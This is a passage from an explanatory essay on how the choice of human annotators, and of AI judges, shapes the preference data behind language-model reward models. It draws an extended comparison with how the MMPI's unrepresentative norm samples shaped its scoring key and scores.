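A test like this strongly favours people who share the artists' taste. If each pair is an independent trial, someone who agrees with the artists 80% of the time has a 63% chance of passing, while someone who agrees 60% of the time has a 5% chance. If applicants divide equally between those two types, more than nine in ten of the resulting annotators would be of the first type. Some of the people who fail will be careless, and the test is there to exclude them, but careful people with unusual taste fail in the same way.

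Of the annotators who passed, 56% were women and 89% were between 18 and 40. They included students, freelancers, artists, teachers and engineers. Ma and colleagues say the group captures the preferences of "fashion-conscious consumers", but their profile doesn't include the number of annotators or their country.

They then filtered the pairs as well as the people. Between 9 and 19 annotators judged each pair, and only pairs with a confidence level above 95% were used for training. Anthropic had filtered less strictly, dropping comparisons in which the worker expressed only the weakest preference. Such filters remove noise, but they also remove the pairs on which people really differ. The reward model must later score contested responses by extrapolating from cases where nearly everyone agreed.

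High agreement is therefore hard to interpret. Annotators in the HPSv3 project agreed 76.5% of the time on average, compared with 59.9% for the previous version of the dataset. Ma and colleagues take this as a sign that the dataset was better constructed. But an entry test that selects people with similar taste would also raise the figure, as would adding real photographs, which may be easier to tell apart from weak generated images.

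### Broader pools and self-selected voters

Some researchers have built preference datasets to record differences between people. PRISM, from 2024, has 1,500 participants from 75 countries, recruited through the research platform Prolific. It includes samples designed to match the adult populations of the United Kingdom and the United States. Yang lists nine traits recorded for each participant, including age, gender, education, religion, employment and English proficiency. Each participant held at most six conversations, so no small group could dominate the data the way Anthropic's 20 highly active workers did. Researchers can draw different samples from PRISM and see how the results change.

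Meta's 2025 Community Alignment dataset is larger, with almost 200,000 comparisons by annotators in the United States, Brazil, India, France and Italy. Both datasets are much better documented than the early commercial ones, but they still cover only people who were online and willing to do the task. The five countries in Community Alignment are also far from representative of chatbot users worldwide.

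NVIDIA's HelpSteer series was built to train good reward models rather than to represent a population. All the annotators for HelpSteer2 (2024) worked in the United States through Scale AI. HelpSteer3 (2025) used separate specialist pools for science, programming and multilingual tasks. Datasets like these are the best public view of current practice, but Chalkidis cautions that nobody outside the companies knows how closely these datasets resemble the private data.

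Other labels come from people no developer recruited. StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, lets users vote on answers, and researchers turn the vote counts into comparisons. More than a million of the 2.9 million comparisons Meta assembled for Llama 2 came from StackExchange, though Meta did not weight all sources equally in training. Anthropic first trained its 2022 reward models on data from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, then on its workers' labels.

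Voters on such sites select themselves twice, by joining and by deciding which answers to vote on. The sites don't publish voters' ages, countries or education alongside the votes, so a developer can't measure or correct for differences between the voters and its own users. The same is true of Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors type a question, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. Very active users also have more influence than occasional ones, unless someone limits the votes per person.

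Self-selected voters have one advantage over contractors, which is that they judge answers to their own questions and know what they wanted. OpenAI's annotators had to guess what a customer wanted from the prompt alone, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that those guesses could be wrong. Ma and colleagues also used people's judgements on their own prompts to train HPSv3. Users of Midjourney, an image generator that offers four pictures per prompt, supplied 150,000 training pairs through their selections. Another 350,000 came from Pick-a-Pic, a dataset that also records users' own choices. Together these make up about a third of the 1.5 million pairs, and none of the people who made these choices took the artists' test.

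### What developers disclose about the current workforce

Chalkidis read the public documents for OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, up to GPT-5 in August 2025. The audit covered ten questions about each, including how the developer hired, selected and trained its annotators, with answers graded from 0 (nothing) to 4 (complete). Only early versions of GPT, Claude and Llama had high-quality documentation.

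OpenAI gave no further information about the annotators for GPT-4 or its successors. For Claude 3, Anthropic said it works with several "data work platforms" that hire and manage the workers, who choose preferred outputs, evaluate them and probe for safety problems. It made a similar statement for Claude 4. Neither statement covers how many workers there are, where they live or how the platforms choose them.

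Google wrote of the first Gemini models that it considers gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity for "certain data creation and evaluation initiatives", but did not make clear whether these include preference data. Google's documents for Gemma and Alibaba's for Qwen contain nothing about annotator selection. Meta mentioned data from "our vendors" for Llama 4 but gave no further detail. Chalkidis could not establish whether the developers of GPT-5 and Claude 4 used human preference data, or how.

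Commercial secrecy is the obvious explanation for developers' silence about their annotators. Chalkidis doesn't rule it out but gives more weight to other causes. Newer documents concentrate on reasoning, images and tool use, the methods for collecting human feedback may not have changed enough to seem worth describing, and AI feedback has replaced some human feedback. The silence would matter less if AI feedback had replaced all human feedback, but vendors still advertise for annotators. Since 2023, journalists have also reported that companies outsource this work around the world, mostly to poorer countries, though developers don't acknowledge this in their own documents.

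Demand has shifted toward specialist annotators. Chatbots now write working software and answer graduate-level questions, and general annotators often can't tell a correct answer from a plausible mistake. In September 2025, Business Insider reported that xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, had laid off at least 500 general annotators. The company said it would expand its team of specialist "AI tutors" tenfold.

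Using specialists is a clear improvement on questions with a right answer, where expertise matters and demographic representation mostly doesn't. But a specialist's comparison rarely concerns correctness alone. A doctor who compares two answers about a diagnosis also judges how blunt to be with a patient and how much risk a patient should accept, and patients may disagree with the doctor on both. The early pools were already much better educated than the general public, and the shift to specialists probably widens that gap. Outsiders can't tell by how much because the developers haven't published figures.

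### When a language model supplies the labels

An AI judge is a language model that supplies preference labels in place of a person. In UltraFeedback, a widely used public dataset from 2023, GPT-4 graded responses from a range of other models. Researchers then used the grades to train reward models, including one of the seven that Yang tested. No human annotator compared those responses, but human judgement still influenced the grades indirectly, because OpenAI had trained GPT-4 with human comparisons. OpenAI has disclosed nothing about the people who made those comparisons beyond what it published for InstructGPT, so the makeup of the indirect annotator pool behind a reward model trained on UltraFeedback is unknown.

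People also shape an AI judge through its instructions. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a large project in which AI judges received nearly the same written guideline as the human annotators. For each comparison, the judge also saw up to eight similar pairs from a smaller set of trusted labels, with notes on the qualities that mattered. The few people who wrote the guideline and labelled those examples thus influenced many comparisons. The judges included models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, each trained on its own mostly undocumented human data, so in practice no one can trace a label back to a group of people.

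In Anthropic's constitutional approach, an AI judge follows a published list of principles, some of which draw on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Anthropic contrasts these explicit values with the implicit values in human feedback. Readers can see the principles and object to them, which they couldn't do with the preferences of 20 MTurk workers. But a principle against harmful responses doesn't settle whether a particular response is harmful, so the judge has to rely on its earlier training to decide.

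*TaP* (2025), which presents a method for generating preference data automatically, reports agreement of over 90% between AI judges and close to 80% between human annotators. It concludes that AI labels reliably reflect human preferences. Agreement among AI judges is poor evidence for that, because models trained on similar text and feedback can share the same mistakes and tastes. Better evidence would show how often the judges match people, and which people they match. A judge could match 80% of human labels overall and still disagree with one group on almost every contested pair.

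An AI judge's consistency also removes information about how much people disagree. If it always picks A over B, it at best matches the majority vote discussed earlier, and only if most people would pick A. Several judges help little if they nearly always agree. Developers can ask a judge to estimate how people would divide, as Padmakumar and colleagues did, but the result is still a guess.

### Annotators who use AI

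Human labels may also contain a language model's judgement. Some projects plan for this. For example, the guideline for human annotators in *Skywork-Reward-V2* included passages about using language models and web search, which the project removed before giving the text to AI judges. A fact-checking tool can make an annotator more accurate, especially on technical questions, but the annotator can also end up letting the tool decide, and the finished label looks the same in both cases.

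Other annotators use AI without permission. In 2023 Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked MTurk workers to summarise medical abstracts, then looked for AI use in their keystrokes and submitted text. They estimated that 33 to 46% of the workers had used a language model. The rate for preference labels could be lower, because picking one of two responses takes less effort than writing a summary, or higher, because it leaves no text to check. Both the tools and the methods for detecting their use have also changed a great deal since 2023.

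Even moderate chatbot use by annotators could change which response ranks first. If 80% of annotators belong to group 1 and each annotator gives one label, A leads. But if a third of the annotators in each group copy a chatbot that ranks the responses as group 2 does, group 1's ranking accounts for only 53% of the labels. That is below the two-thirds threshold, so B leads.

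## Test norms drawn from unrepresentative groups

Outsiders know far more about the norm samples of well-known tests than about most annotator pools, so they can trace how a narrow sample affects scores. The best example is the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a questionnaire that psychologists use to assess mental disorders, screen police recruits and prepare evidence for courts. The psychologist Starke Hathaway and the physician J. C. McKinley published it in 1943. They used the same comparison group to set the norms and to build the scoring key, so the MMPI is a closer parallel to a reward model than most tests are.

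### The Minnesota visitors

A person taking the original MMPI answered "true" or "false" to 566 statements. Psychologists scored the answers on ten clinical scales, most named after diagnoses of the time, such as hypochondriasis and schizophrenia. They used other scales to check whether the person was exaggerating or hiding problems. They converted each raw score to a T score, which is scaled like an IQ but has a mean of 50 and an SD of 10, and usually treated a T score of 70 or more as abnormal.

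The original MMPI norms came from 724 friends and relatives of patients at the University of Minnesota's hospitals. According to Aamodt's short radio history, a visitor in 1937 might be tapped on the shoulder and asked, "Would you like to take a test?" The researchers turned away only people under a doctor's care, according to Pearson's textbook chapter *The Evolution of the MMPI, MMPI-2, and MMPI-2-RF*. The visitors were all white and matched Minnesotans aged 16 to 55 fairly well on sex and marital status. Brokaw (2024), in *Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI)*, reports that they were mostly rural, of Scandinavian descent and educated to eighth grade.

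This group was unsurprising for a Minnesota hospital in the 1930s, when few non-white people lived in the state and eight years of school was ordinary for American adults. In Moses's terms, these were convenience norms, and they became a problem when psychologists elsewhere adopted the test. Hathaway encouraged wide use. According to *Starke R. Hathaway*, a biographical article, he believed the same norms should serve adolescents, the elderly and people from other cultures.

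### How the visitors shaped the scoring key

Developers of earlier questionnaires had decided for themselves which answers were signs of a disorder, and they often guessed wrong. One popular inventory included the question "Are you critical of others?" When researchers checked in 1934, 69% of normal people answered yes, compared with 32% of neurotic patients.

Hathaway and McKinley let the data decide. For the hypochondriasis scale, they took 50 patients with a clear diagnosis and compared their answers with those of normal groups. They kept a statement if the shares answering "true" differed by at least two standard errors, meaning that z was above 2 or below −2:

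z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares in the two groups, n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes, and p is the share in both groups combined.

Pearson works through two statements similar to real ones. About 81% of 262 normal people agreed that they were in good health most of the time, but only 34% of the patients did. That gives a z of 6.8, so the statement is included in the scale and answering "false" adds a point. Only 4% of the normal people and 10% of the patients agreed that they had headaches more often than most people. That gives a z of about 1.9 in absolute value (the chapter gives 0.6, an arithmetic error), so the statement narrowly misses the cutoff.

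Small changes in the comparison group would have changed these results. If nine of the 262 normal people had reported frequent headaches instead of ten, z would have reached 2.05 and the headache statement would have passed this step, though a later rule against rare answers might still have removed it. If the comparison group had come from a place where only 40% of people felt healthy, z for the health statement would have been about 0.8, and "false" would not have earned a point even with the same answers from patients.

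Hathaway and McKinley knew that patients might differ from visitors in ways other than illness, so they also compared the patients with 265 high school graduates and 265 skilled workers to check for effects of age, class and education. They dropped statements that seemed to reflect marital or economic status. Their main sample was entirely white, so they could not use it to check for effects of race.

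Ben-Porath and Tellegen (2020) explain in the *Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory-3 (MMPI-3) Technical Manual* that the patient groups followed the diagnostic system of the 1930s. The key therefore also depended partly on how doctors of that period classified their patients. For the masculinity–femininity scale, Hathaway had extra statements that the visitors had never answered, so he used 54 male soldiers as one of the comparison groups instead.

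The visitors most directly influenced the Infrequency scale, which is meant to detect people who exaggerate their symptoms or misunderstand the statements. Its 64 items were mostly statements that few visitors had answered in a particular way. Someone from a community where those answers are common can score high just by being unlike the visitors. Testing thousands more people from the same hospital would have measured the rarity of each answer more precisely, but people from such communities could still have scored high for the same reason.

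### Later samples against the old norms

In the 1980s, a team at the Mayo Clinic tested how well the original MMPI norms still fit. In *The aging MMPI*, Colligan, Osborne and colleagues (1984) drew a random sample of 1,408 adults aged 18 to 99 who lived within 50 miles of Rochester, Minnesota, none of whom was under care for a disabling condition. In a 1985 follow-up, Osborne, Swenson and Offord reported that the sample's pattern of answers differed significantly from the original norms.

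Parisien (2023), in *From MMPI to MMPI-2-RF/MMPI-3*, puts the average in newer samples roughly five points above 50 on the old norms. This shift matters most near the cutoff of 70. If scores are normally distributed with an SD of 10, about 6.7% of ordinary people will score above 70 and look abnormal when the average is 55, almost three times the 2.3% who will when it is 50.

Race and region probably don't explain this shift. Colligan, Osborne and colleagues (1984), in *The MMPI*, describe their sample as similar to the original one, and both samples came from the same part of the country. People may have changed over 40 years, or the hospital visitors may have been unusual even then.

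A third explanation, from Parisien, is that the procedure changed. In the 1940s examinees sorted cards into "true", "false" and "don't know", and left about 30 statements unanswered on average. With later answer sheets they skipped almost none, so they had more chances to earn points. This is plausible, but 30 statements is only about 5% of the test. A 33-item scale would lose fewer than two answers on average, and a lost answer lowers the score only if it would have earned a point. Skipped items could explain a five-point rise only if people mostly skipped the statements that would have raised their scores.

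Like the original sample, the Mayo sample excluded people under care for certain conditions, so its definition of normal was narrow. Medical patients have long scored higher than the general norms on the first three clinical scales, one of which counts bodily complaints. A sample that leaves out sick people can show how healthy people answer, but it makes a physically ill person look more disturbed.

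### New norms on an old key

The University of Minnesota Press published the MMPI-2, a revised test, in 1989, with norms from 2,600 adults in several regions of the United States. *Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory-2*, a product page from the distributor, Pearson, lists 1,138 men and 1,462 women. The MMPI-3 followed in 2020, with norms from 810 men and 810 women. Pearson's brochure *A New Norm with updated items, scales, and normative samples* compares the two samples with census projections for 2020.

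| | MMPI (1943) | MMPI-2 (1989) | MMPI-3 (2020) | US projection for 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the sample | 724 | 2,600 | 1,620 | – |
| White | 100% | 81.8% | 60.3% | 62.5% |
| Black | 0% | 11.6% | 12.4% | 12.2% |
| Hispanic | Not reported | 2.9% | 14.0% | 16.8% |
| Asian | 0% | 0.6% | 5.1% | 6.0% |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | Mostly eighth-grade schooling | 45.8% | 34.8% | 31.4% |
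| Aged 60 or over | None | 21.3% | 22.7% | 29.8% |

Pearson describes the MMPI-2 sample as representative of the US population. It was much closer to the population than the hospital visitors were, but it was more educated than the population instead of less. Nearly half the sample had a degree, which would have been too high a share even in 2020, when graduates were more common. Hispanic Americans made up 2.9% of the sample, compared with about 9% of the population in the 1990 census.

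The MMPI-3 sample corrected most of this. It still has slightly too many graduates and too few Hispanic people, and it is short of older people. Those aged 80 or over make up 2.1% of the sample (about 34 people), less than half their share of the population. The MMPI-3 was also the first version to include Spanish-language norms for use in the United States, according to the University of Minnesota's *New Release of World-Standard Psych Test for Today's Population*.

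The MMPI-2 updated the norms but kept most of the old scoring key. Parisien reports that its developers didn't retest the clinical scales on new groups of patients. They removed only 13 items from the original clinical scales and the three main validity scales. The hypochondriasis scale lost one of its 33 items, and the depression scale lost three of its 60. The 1989 test therefore compared examinees with a national sample but still gave them points for answers that had distinguished patients from Minnesota visitors half a century earlier.

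Parisien regards this continuity as the main strength of the MMPI-2. Thousands of studies had linked scores on the old scales to people's behaviour, and psychologists relied on those links more than on the scales' outdated names. A new scoring key would have put those links at risk. This defence is reasonable, but only for the kinds of people who took part in those studies.

The MMPI-2-RF, a restructured version from 2008, instead introduced new scales but kept the norm group from the 1980s. The scales were built mainly by finding groups of items that people tend to answer alike. The MMPI-3 then combined scales of this kind with a new norm group. Of its 335 items, 72 are new.

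New norms can change which of a person's scores is highest, even though they don't change how examinees rank on any one scale. Psychologists often interpret an MMPI profile by its two highest scales. Suppose someone has a T score of 74 on depression and 72 on hypomania. If new norms lower the depression score by five points and the hypomania score by one, the same answers now make hypomania the highest scale.

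The MMPI-2 also lowered the threshold for an abnormal T score from 70 to 65. If the new norms lowered most people's scores by about five points, a raw score that used to convert to a T score of 70 would now convert to about 65, so the lower threshold would flag many of the same people as before.

Shifting a reward model's scores so that a new set of demonstrations averages zero would be a similarly limited update, because the old annotators' preferences would still determine which response ranks first.

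### Black and white Americans' scores

In many early studies, Black Americans scored higher on average than white Americans on several MMPI scales. Some psychologists blamed the all-white norm sample. That sample was a good reason to distrust the test, but the norms alone could not have created the gap, because psychologists converted raw scores to standard scores in the same way for both groups.

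Suppose white examinees average 20 raw points on a scale and Black examinees average 23, with an SD of 5 in each group. If the norm sample is all white, the average T scores are 50 and 56. If the publisher replaces it with a sample that is 12% Black, the norm mean rises to 20.36 and the SD to about 5.1. The average T scores become 49.3 and 55.2, so the gap shrinks from 6 points to 5.9. If scores are normally distributed within each group, the share of Black examinees with T scores above 70 falls from about 8% to about 7%.

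The rest of the gap must come from differences between the examinees or from the scoring key. Black examinees may have had more of the distress the scale measures, for example because of poverty or discrimination. Or the key may have given them points for answers that were not signs of disorder. For instance, someone who reports being treated unfairly could be paranoid or could be describing their treatment accurately.

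To separate these explanations, *MMPI differences among black, Mexican-American, and white male offenders* (1977) compared the groups before and after matching them on social status, measured by education and occupation. Differences between Black and white men on the hypomania, hysteria, and defensiveness scales appeared to reflect culture. Differences on the masculinity–femininity scale and a measure of alcoholism seemed to come from social status. The results suggest that no single explanation fits the whole test, but men convicted of crimes do not represent the general population.

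Matching is also hard to interpret. If discrimination keeps people out of good schools and jobs, and this harms their mental health, comparing only people with equal schooling and jobs removes part of a real difference between groups. A gap that remains after matching could reflect real distress from causes other than schooling and jobs. Dahlstrom, Lachar and Dahlstrom went further in *MMPI Patterns of American Minorities* (1986), looking at people's actual symptoms as well as their social status.

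Symptoms matter because a fair test and a biased one can both produce a gap in average scores. Equal averages wouldn't prove fairness either, because a biased scoring key could hide a real difference. It is more informative to check whether the same score predicts the same thing in both groups. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white examinees all score above 70, and careful interviews find a disorder in 60 of each. High scores are equally good warnings for both groups. If interviews find a disorder in 60 of the white examinees but only 40 of the Black examinees, the test raises too many false alarms about Black people.

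Researchers can make the same comparison across the whole range of scores with a regression:

symptoms = a + bT + cG + d(T × G)

G is 1 for Black examinees and 0 for white examinees. If c and d are both zero, a given T score predicts the same level of symptoms in both groups. If d is zero and c is negative, Black examinees have fewer symptoms than white examinees with the same score, so the test overstates their problems.

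This check has two weaknesses. The measure of symptoms can share the test's bias. If clinicians are too quick to diagnose schizophrenia in Black patients, a test with the same fault will look accurate. Measurement error can also make predictions differ slightly between groups, even when every item works equally well in both. Suppose the true average is 50 for white examinees and 56 for Black examinees, and 80% of the variation in scores within each group reflects real differences. A score of 70 then implies an expected true score of 66 for a white examinee and about 67 for a Black examinee. Predictive evidence is still much more useful than average scores, provided the outcome is measured independently of the test.

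### When leaving a group out matters

Leaving a group out of a norm sample changes the norms only if its scores would have been different. The error in the mean is easy to calculate:

population mean − sample mean = share left out × (mean of those left out − sample mean)

If the missing group has the same mean score as everyone else, leaving it out doesn't change the norm's mean, however large the group is. The spread of scores can still be wrong, but only if the missing group's scores vary more or less than everyone else's.

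Early intelligence tests for children had a similar gap. The 1937 revision of the Stanford–Binet took its norms from about 3,200 white children born in the United States. The first Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children, from 1949, used 2,200 white children. Publishers of both tests added non-white children to their norms in the 1970s, in revisions that also updated the ageing norms.

Suppose such a sample leaves out a tenth of children, who would have averaged 10 IQ points below the rest because their schools were worse. The norm sample's mean is one point too high, so every child, white or not, gets an IQ about one point too low. That could move a few children below a cutoff for special education.

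The problem is more serious when the items work differently for the missing group, because new norms can't fix that. *Validity of the MMPI with native Americans* (1980) examined 142 American Indian patients from Pacific Northwest tribes. Their profiles all looked alike, with high scores on the schizophrenia, psychopathic deviate and paranoia scales. No clinical scale distinguished nonpsychotic depressed patients from patients with schizophrenia. Separate norms could have lowered these scores, but they would have done so for both kinds of patient, so a psychologist would have been no better able to tell them apart.

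The study attributed the similarity to culture. That may be right, but the MMPI also separates diagnoses poorly in other populations. Brokaw notes, for example, that people without paranoia can also score high on the paranoia scale. A stronger test would give the MMPI to white patients with the same diagnoses in the same clinics and see whether it separated those diagnoses better.

Developers can miss a faulty item even when their sample includes a small group in proportion to its numbers. Suppose that among the 88% majority, 34% of patients and 81% of normal people answer "true" to the health statement, but among the other 12%, half of each group does. The combined shares are about 36% and 77%. With Hathaway and McKinley's group sizes, z is still about 6, so the statement stays in the key even though it is useless for the minority. To find the fault, developers need to analyse the minority's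 answers separately, with enough people to do so. The MMPI-3 sample includes about 83 Asian Americans, and few of them would have any particular disorder.

Likewise, in the A/B/C example, A ranks first whether group 2 supplies 12% of the labels or none. The developer would see the disagreement about A only by looking at group 2's labels separately.

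## What changes in a reward model when its annotators change

The A/B/C examples use invented preferences to show that a new mix of annotators can change which response ranks first. To learn how often this happens with real people, researchers would need to train several reward models from the same language model, on the same prompts and responses, and vary only the annotators. Some published studies come close to this, but most also vary something else or examine finished models whose annotators nobody can identify.

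### Training on different groups' ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, varied the annotators most directly. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany and asked each to rate five chatbot responses to prompts about gender. The responses came from a model without safety filtering so that some would be offensive. Participants rated each response on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, which gave 27,375 ratings. People of all backgrounds rated responses from the same set of 1,761, so differences between groups should not come from differences in topic. About three people rated each response, and their scores differed 85% of the time.

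Average ratings also differed between groups. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. These figures come from a regression on the odds of a higher rating, so they probably refer to odds, not points on the scale.

Ali and colleagues then trained separate models on different groups' ratings, with equal numbers of ratings in each comparison, and repeated this with seven language models. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the results. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on white participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than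 those trained on Black participants'. These differences, about three to five percentage points, are statistically significant but small. They also appeared only in the quality that people had rated. For example, training on women's toxicity ratings rather than men's had no clear effect on emotional awareness.

Conservatives and Black participants saw more emotional awareness in the original responses, but models trained on their ratings unexpectedly showed less. Perhaps generous ratings make a weaker training signal. GPT-4o-mini, which scored the models, may also have a standard for emotional awareness closer to that of white liberals. Its scores had 85% agreement with human experts' judgements, but the experts were a selected group too. Black users might well find a model trained on Black participants' ratings more emotionally aware, and the best way to find out would be to ask them to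 rate it.

Some of the researchers' choices had larger effects than the raters' backgrounds. For toxicity, they compared three rating scales and five ways of handling disagreement, measuring each against the same language models before training.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All ratings, five-point scale | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each response | −0.229 |
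| All ratings, three-point scale | −0.225 |
| All ratings, two-point scale | −0.198 |
| Majority rating for each response | −0.158 |
| First rater's score only | −0.146 |
| Only responses with full agreement | −0.039 |

Using a majority vote instead of all the ratings lowered performance by 0.084, more than twice the difference between training on women's ratings and men's. Some of this drop could come from having less data. Only about 15% of the responses, or roughly 260, had full agreement, and with three raters and five options, many responses have no majority. But the amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because the average rating did much better than the first rater's score, even though each supplies one rating per response. This is presumably because the average draws on everyone who rated the response.

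The researchers trained all these models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which doesn't use a reward model. DPO uses the same Bradley–Terry formula as reward models, so a group's ratings should shift a reward model in the same direction, though perhaps not by the same amount. They also tried GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that optimises a numerical reward. When they trained for both qualities at once, DPO cut toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO by only 0.020. If GRPO shrank the difference between men's and women's ratings as much, that difference would be hard to detect in a dataset of this size.

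### Letting different people choose the model

Annotators can also influence which finished model a company releases. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues tested this in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, using their census-matched samples from the United Kingdom and the United States. They drew a random group of participants, found which of 21 language models that group rated highest on average, and calculated how much other people would have liked that model. They repeated this with groups of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people from the whole sample, then with groups of 100 men, 100 white people and 100 people aged 45 or over.

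Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that the population liked less. Groups from one part of the population tended to pick models that suited everyone else worse. In the US sample, all-white groups picked models that suited the population as a whole better than those picked by representative groups, but suited non-white people worse.

An all-white group can pick the model with the higher average rating more often than a representative group does and still leave non-white people worse off. Suppose 75% of the population is white. White people rate model X at 70 and model Y at 68, while everyone else rates X at 60 and Y at 65. The population averages are 67.5 for X and 67.25 for Y. An all-white group prefers X by two points and usually picks it. A representative group prefers X by only a quarter of a point, so its choice is close to a coin toss. All-white groups therefore pick X more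 often, and each time they do, non-white people get a model they rate five points lower than Y.

No choice of group could have satisfied everyone. Even the best model for the US sample was a participant's favourite only 45% of the time, when compared with at most three other models.

The models' rankings also changed with participants' location. Mistral 7B, a small model, rose seven places among people in Africa, and a Llama model of the same size fell seven places among people in Asia. Some of this is surely chance, because even random samples of 100 people could barely separate the top ten models. OpenAI used fewer than 100 annotators for InstructGPT, although each judged far more responses than a PRISM participant did.

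Annotators' age may matter more than their politics or ethnicity. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) reports that a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Dividing people at random would also produce some differences, so these averages probably overstate the real differences. People aged 55 or over declared ties in 12.5% of comparisons, compared with 9.7% for those under 35, so a developer who discards ties would lose a larger share of the older annotators' judgements.

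Participants in both studies compared finished models, whereas a reward model scores individual responses, using something close to a Borda count of annotators' preferences. We therefore can't infer from the size of these shifts how much its rewards would change with a new pool of annotators.

### Audits of finished reward models

Other researchers start with a finished reward model and ask whose opinions it matches. Yang compared seven public reward models with the answers of 60 US demographic groups to 493 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys. Each model scored every answer option, and Yang converted the scores into shares with the Bradley–Terry formula, extended to more than two options. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three ordered options become shares of 67%, 24% and 9%.

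Yang then compared these shares with each group's actual answers. For a question with N ordered options,

alignment = 1 − (sum of the gaps between running totals) / (N − 1)

If a group split 50–30–20 across the three options, its running totals are 50% and 80%, while the model's are 67% and 91%. The gaps add up to 0.28, and subtracting half of that from 1 gives an alignment of 0.86. Yang averaged this over all the questions and ranked the groups for each model.

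The seven models ranked the groups in a similar order, with a mean correlation of 0.67, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was highest among income groups (0.91), parties (0.83) and age groups (0.80), and much lower among ethnic groups (0.30). The models best matched Southerners with less formal education. Most annotators in the early commercial pools had degrees, so this match would be surprising if the rewards simply reproduced annotators' opinions.

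The similar rankings do not show that annotators caused the pattern. The models came from five developers who used different preference data, in one case graded by GPT-4. The annotators may have shared some opinions, but the models may also have picked up similar opinions from the text they were trained on before preference training. Separating these explanations would require an experiment that changes only the annotators.

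The way Yang measured alignment could also create a shared pattern. A reward model that gives three options equal rewards has an alignment of 0.85 with the group that divided 50–30–20 but only 0.625 with a group that divided 80–15–5. Any model with nearly equal rewards will match divided groups better than united ones, whatever its annotators thought. This might help explain why groups with more extreme political views had relatively low alignment.

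The size of the rewards also affects alignment. Doubling the rewards in the earlier example to 4, 2 and 0 keeps the options in the same order but lowers alignment from 0.86 to 0.72. Yang found that the overall level of alignment depended mainly on the model, and some of the differences between models may come from the scale of their rewards rather than the opinions those rewards reflect.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, avoided both problems by using only the order of the rewards. They counted how often each of nine reward models preferred the same response as the PRISM participant who had written the prompt and rated the responses. For each trait, they reported the gap in agreement between the best-matched and worst-matched groups. Depending on the model, this gap was 8 to 16 percentage points for religion and 1 to 6 for gender.

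The gap for religion is partly due to small samples. There are more religious groups than gender groups, and some are very small, so chance alone will produce a wider gap between the highest and lowest groups. For one model, a gap of 10 points between religious groups was not statistically significant. The gaps by location and ethnicity were smaller than those by religion, but the statistical evidence for them was usually stronger.

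Two of the nine models were built on the same language model, Mistral 7B, but trained on different preference data. The gap for religion was 14.9 points in one and 9.9 in the other, and the gap for location was 8.1 and 5.1. The order reversed for marital status, with gaps of 2.2 and 5.1. The choice of preference data probably made a difference, but the datasets differed in more than their annotators. Li and colleagues suggest that developers are recruiting annotators unevenly across the world. This is plausible, but nobody has traced the gaps to particular annotators.

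Gaps between groups can also shrink without new annotators. Li and colleagues retrained one reward model to give similar scores to answers that a language model had written from different groups' perspectives. The average gap fell from 5.5 to 3.1 points, but the reward model's score on a benchmark of difficult chat comparisons fell from 84.9 to 73.9.

### Demographic groups and individual people

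If demographic groups had sharply different preferences, people within each group would mostly agree. In the study by Ali and colleagues they often didn't. The researchers measured agreement about toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. It ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants, and was 0.38 among both women and men. Two women's ratings of the same response therefore differed, on average, about 62% as much as two ratings paired at random.

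Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested whether a model could learn how groups judge text. They combined five datasets in which 2,614 people had rated the politeness, offensiveness, intimacy, sentiment or safety of texts. They trained a Llama model, with the same kind of scoring layer that reward models use, to predict each person's ratings. One version received only the text. Others also received the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), a number identifying the annotator, or both.

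For annotators whose other ratings were in the training data, demographics improved the predictions a little, and the identifying number improved them much more. Adding demographics to the number brought almost no further gain. For new annotators, demographics hardly helped. Most of the improvement in the first group came from people with a unique combination of traits, such as the only Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, because their demographics were enough to identify them.

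Orlikowski and colleagues also cite an analysis in which annotators' traits explained less than 10% of the variation in ratings. They mention exceptions, including a study that found effects of race when the texts were about race. Their own annotators were all in the United States, so they could not test differences between countries.

Even weak demographic differences can matter, because a reward model learns from the whole pool of annotators. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 60% of one and 40% of the other prefer response A to response B. The variance between the groups is 0.1², or 0.01, and the total variance of an evenly split binary choice is 0.25, so group membership explains only 4% of the variation. Predicting a person's choice from their group would be right 60% of the time. Yet a reward model trained on the first group would score A higher, and one trained on the second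 would score B higher by the same amount. Training a language model on these rewards can magnify small differences, so the two resulting language models could give opposite answers almost every time.

This reversal can happen only when opinion is nearly even. If 90% of one group and 86% of the other prefer A, A leads by 2.2 with the first group and by 1.8 with the second, so it wins either way. Changing the demographic mix should therefore matter most for the contested prompts that developers often filter out.

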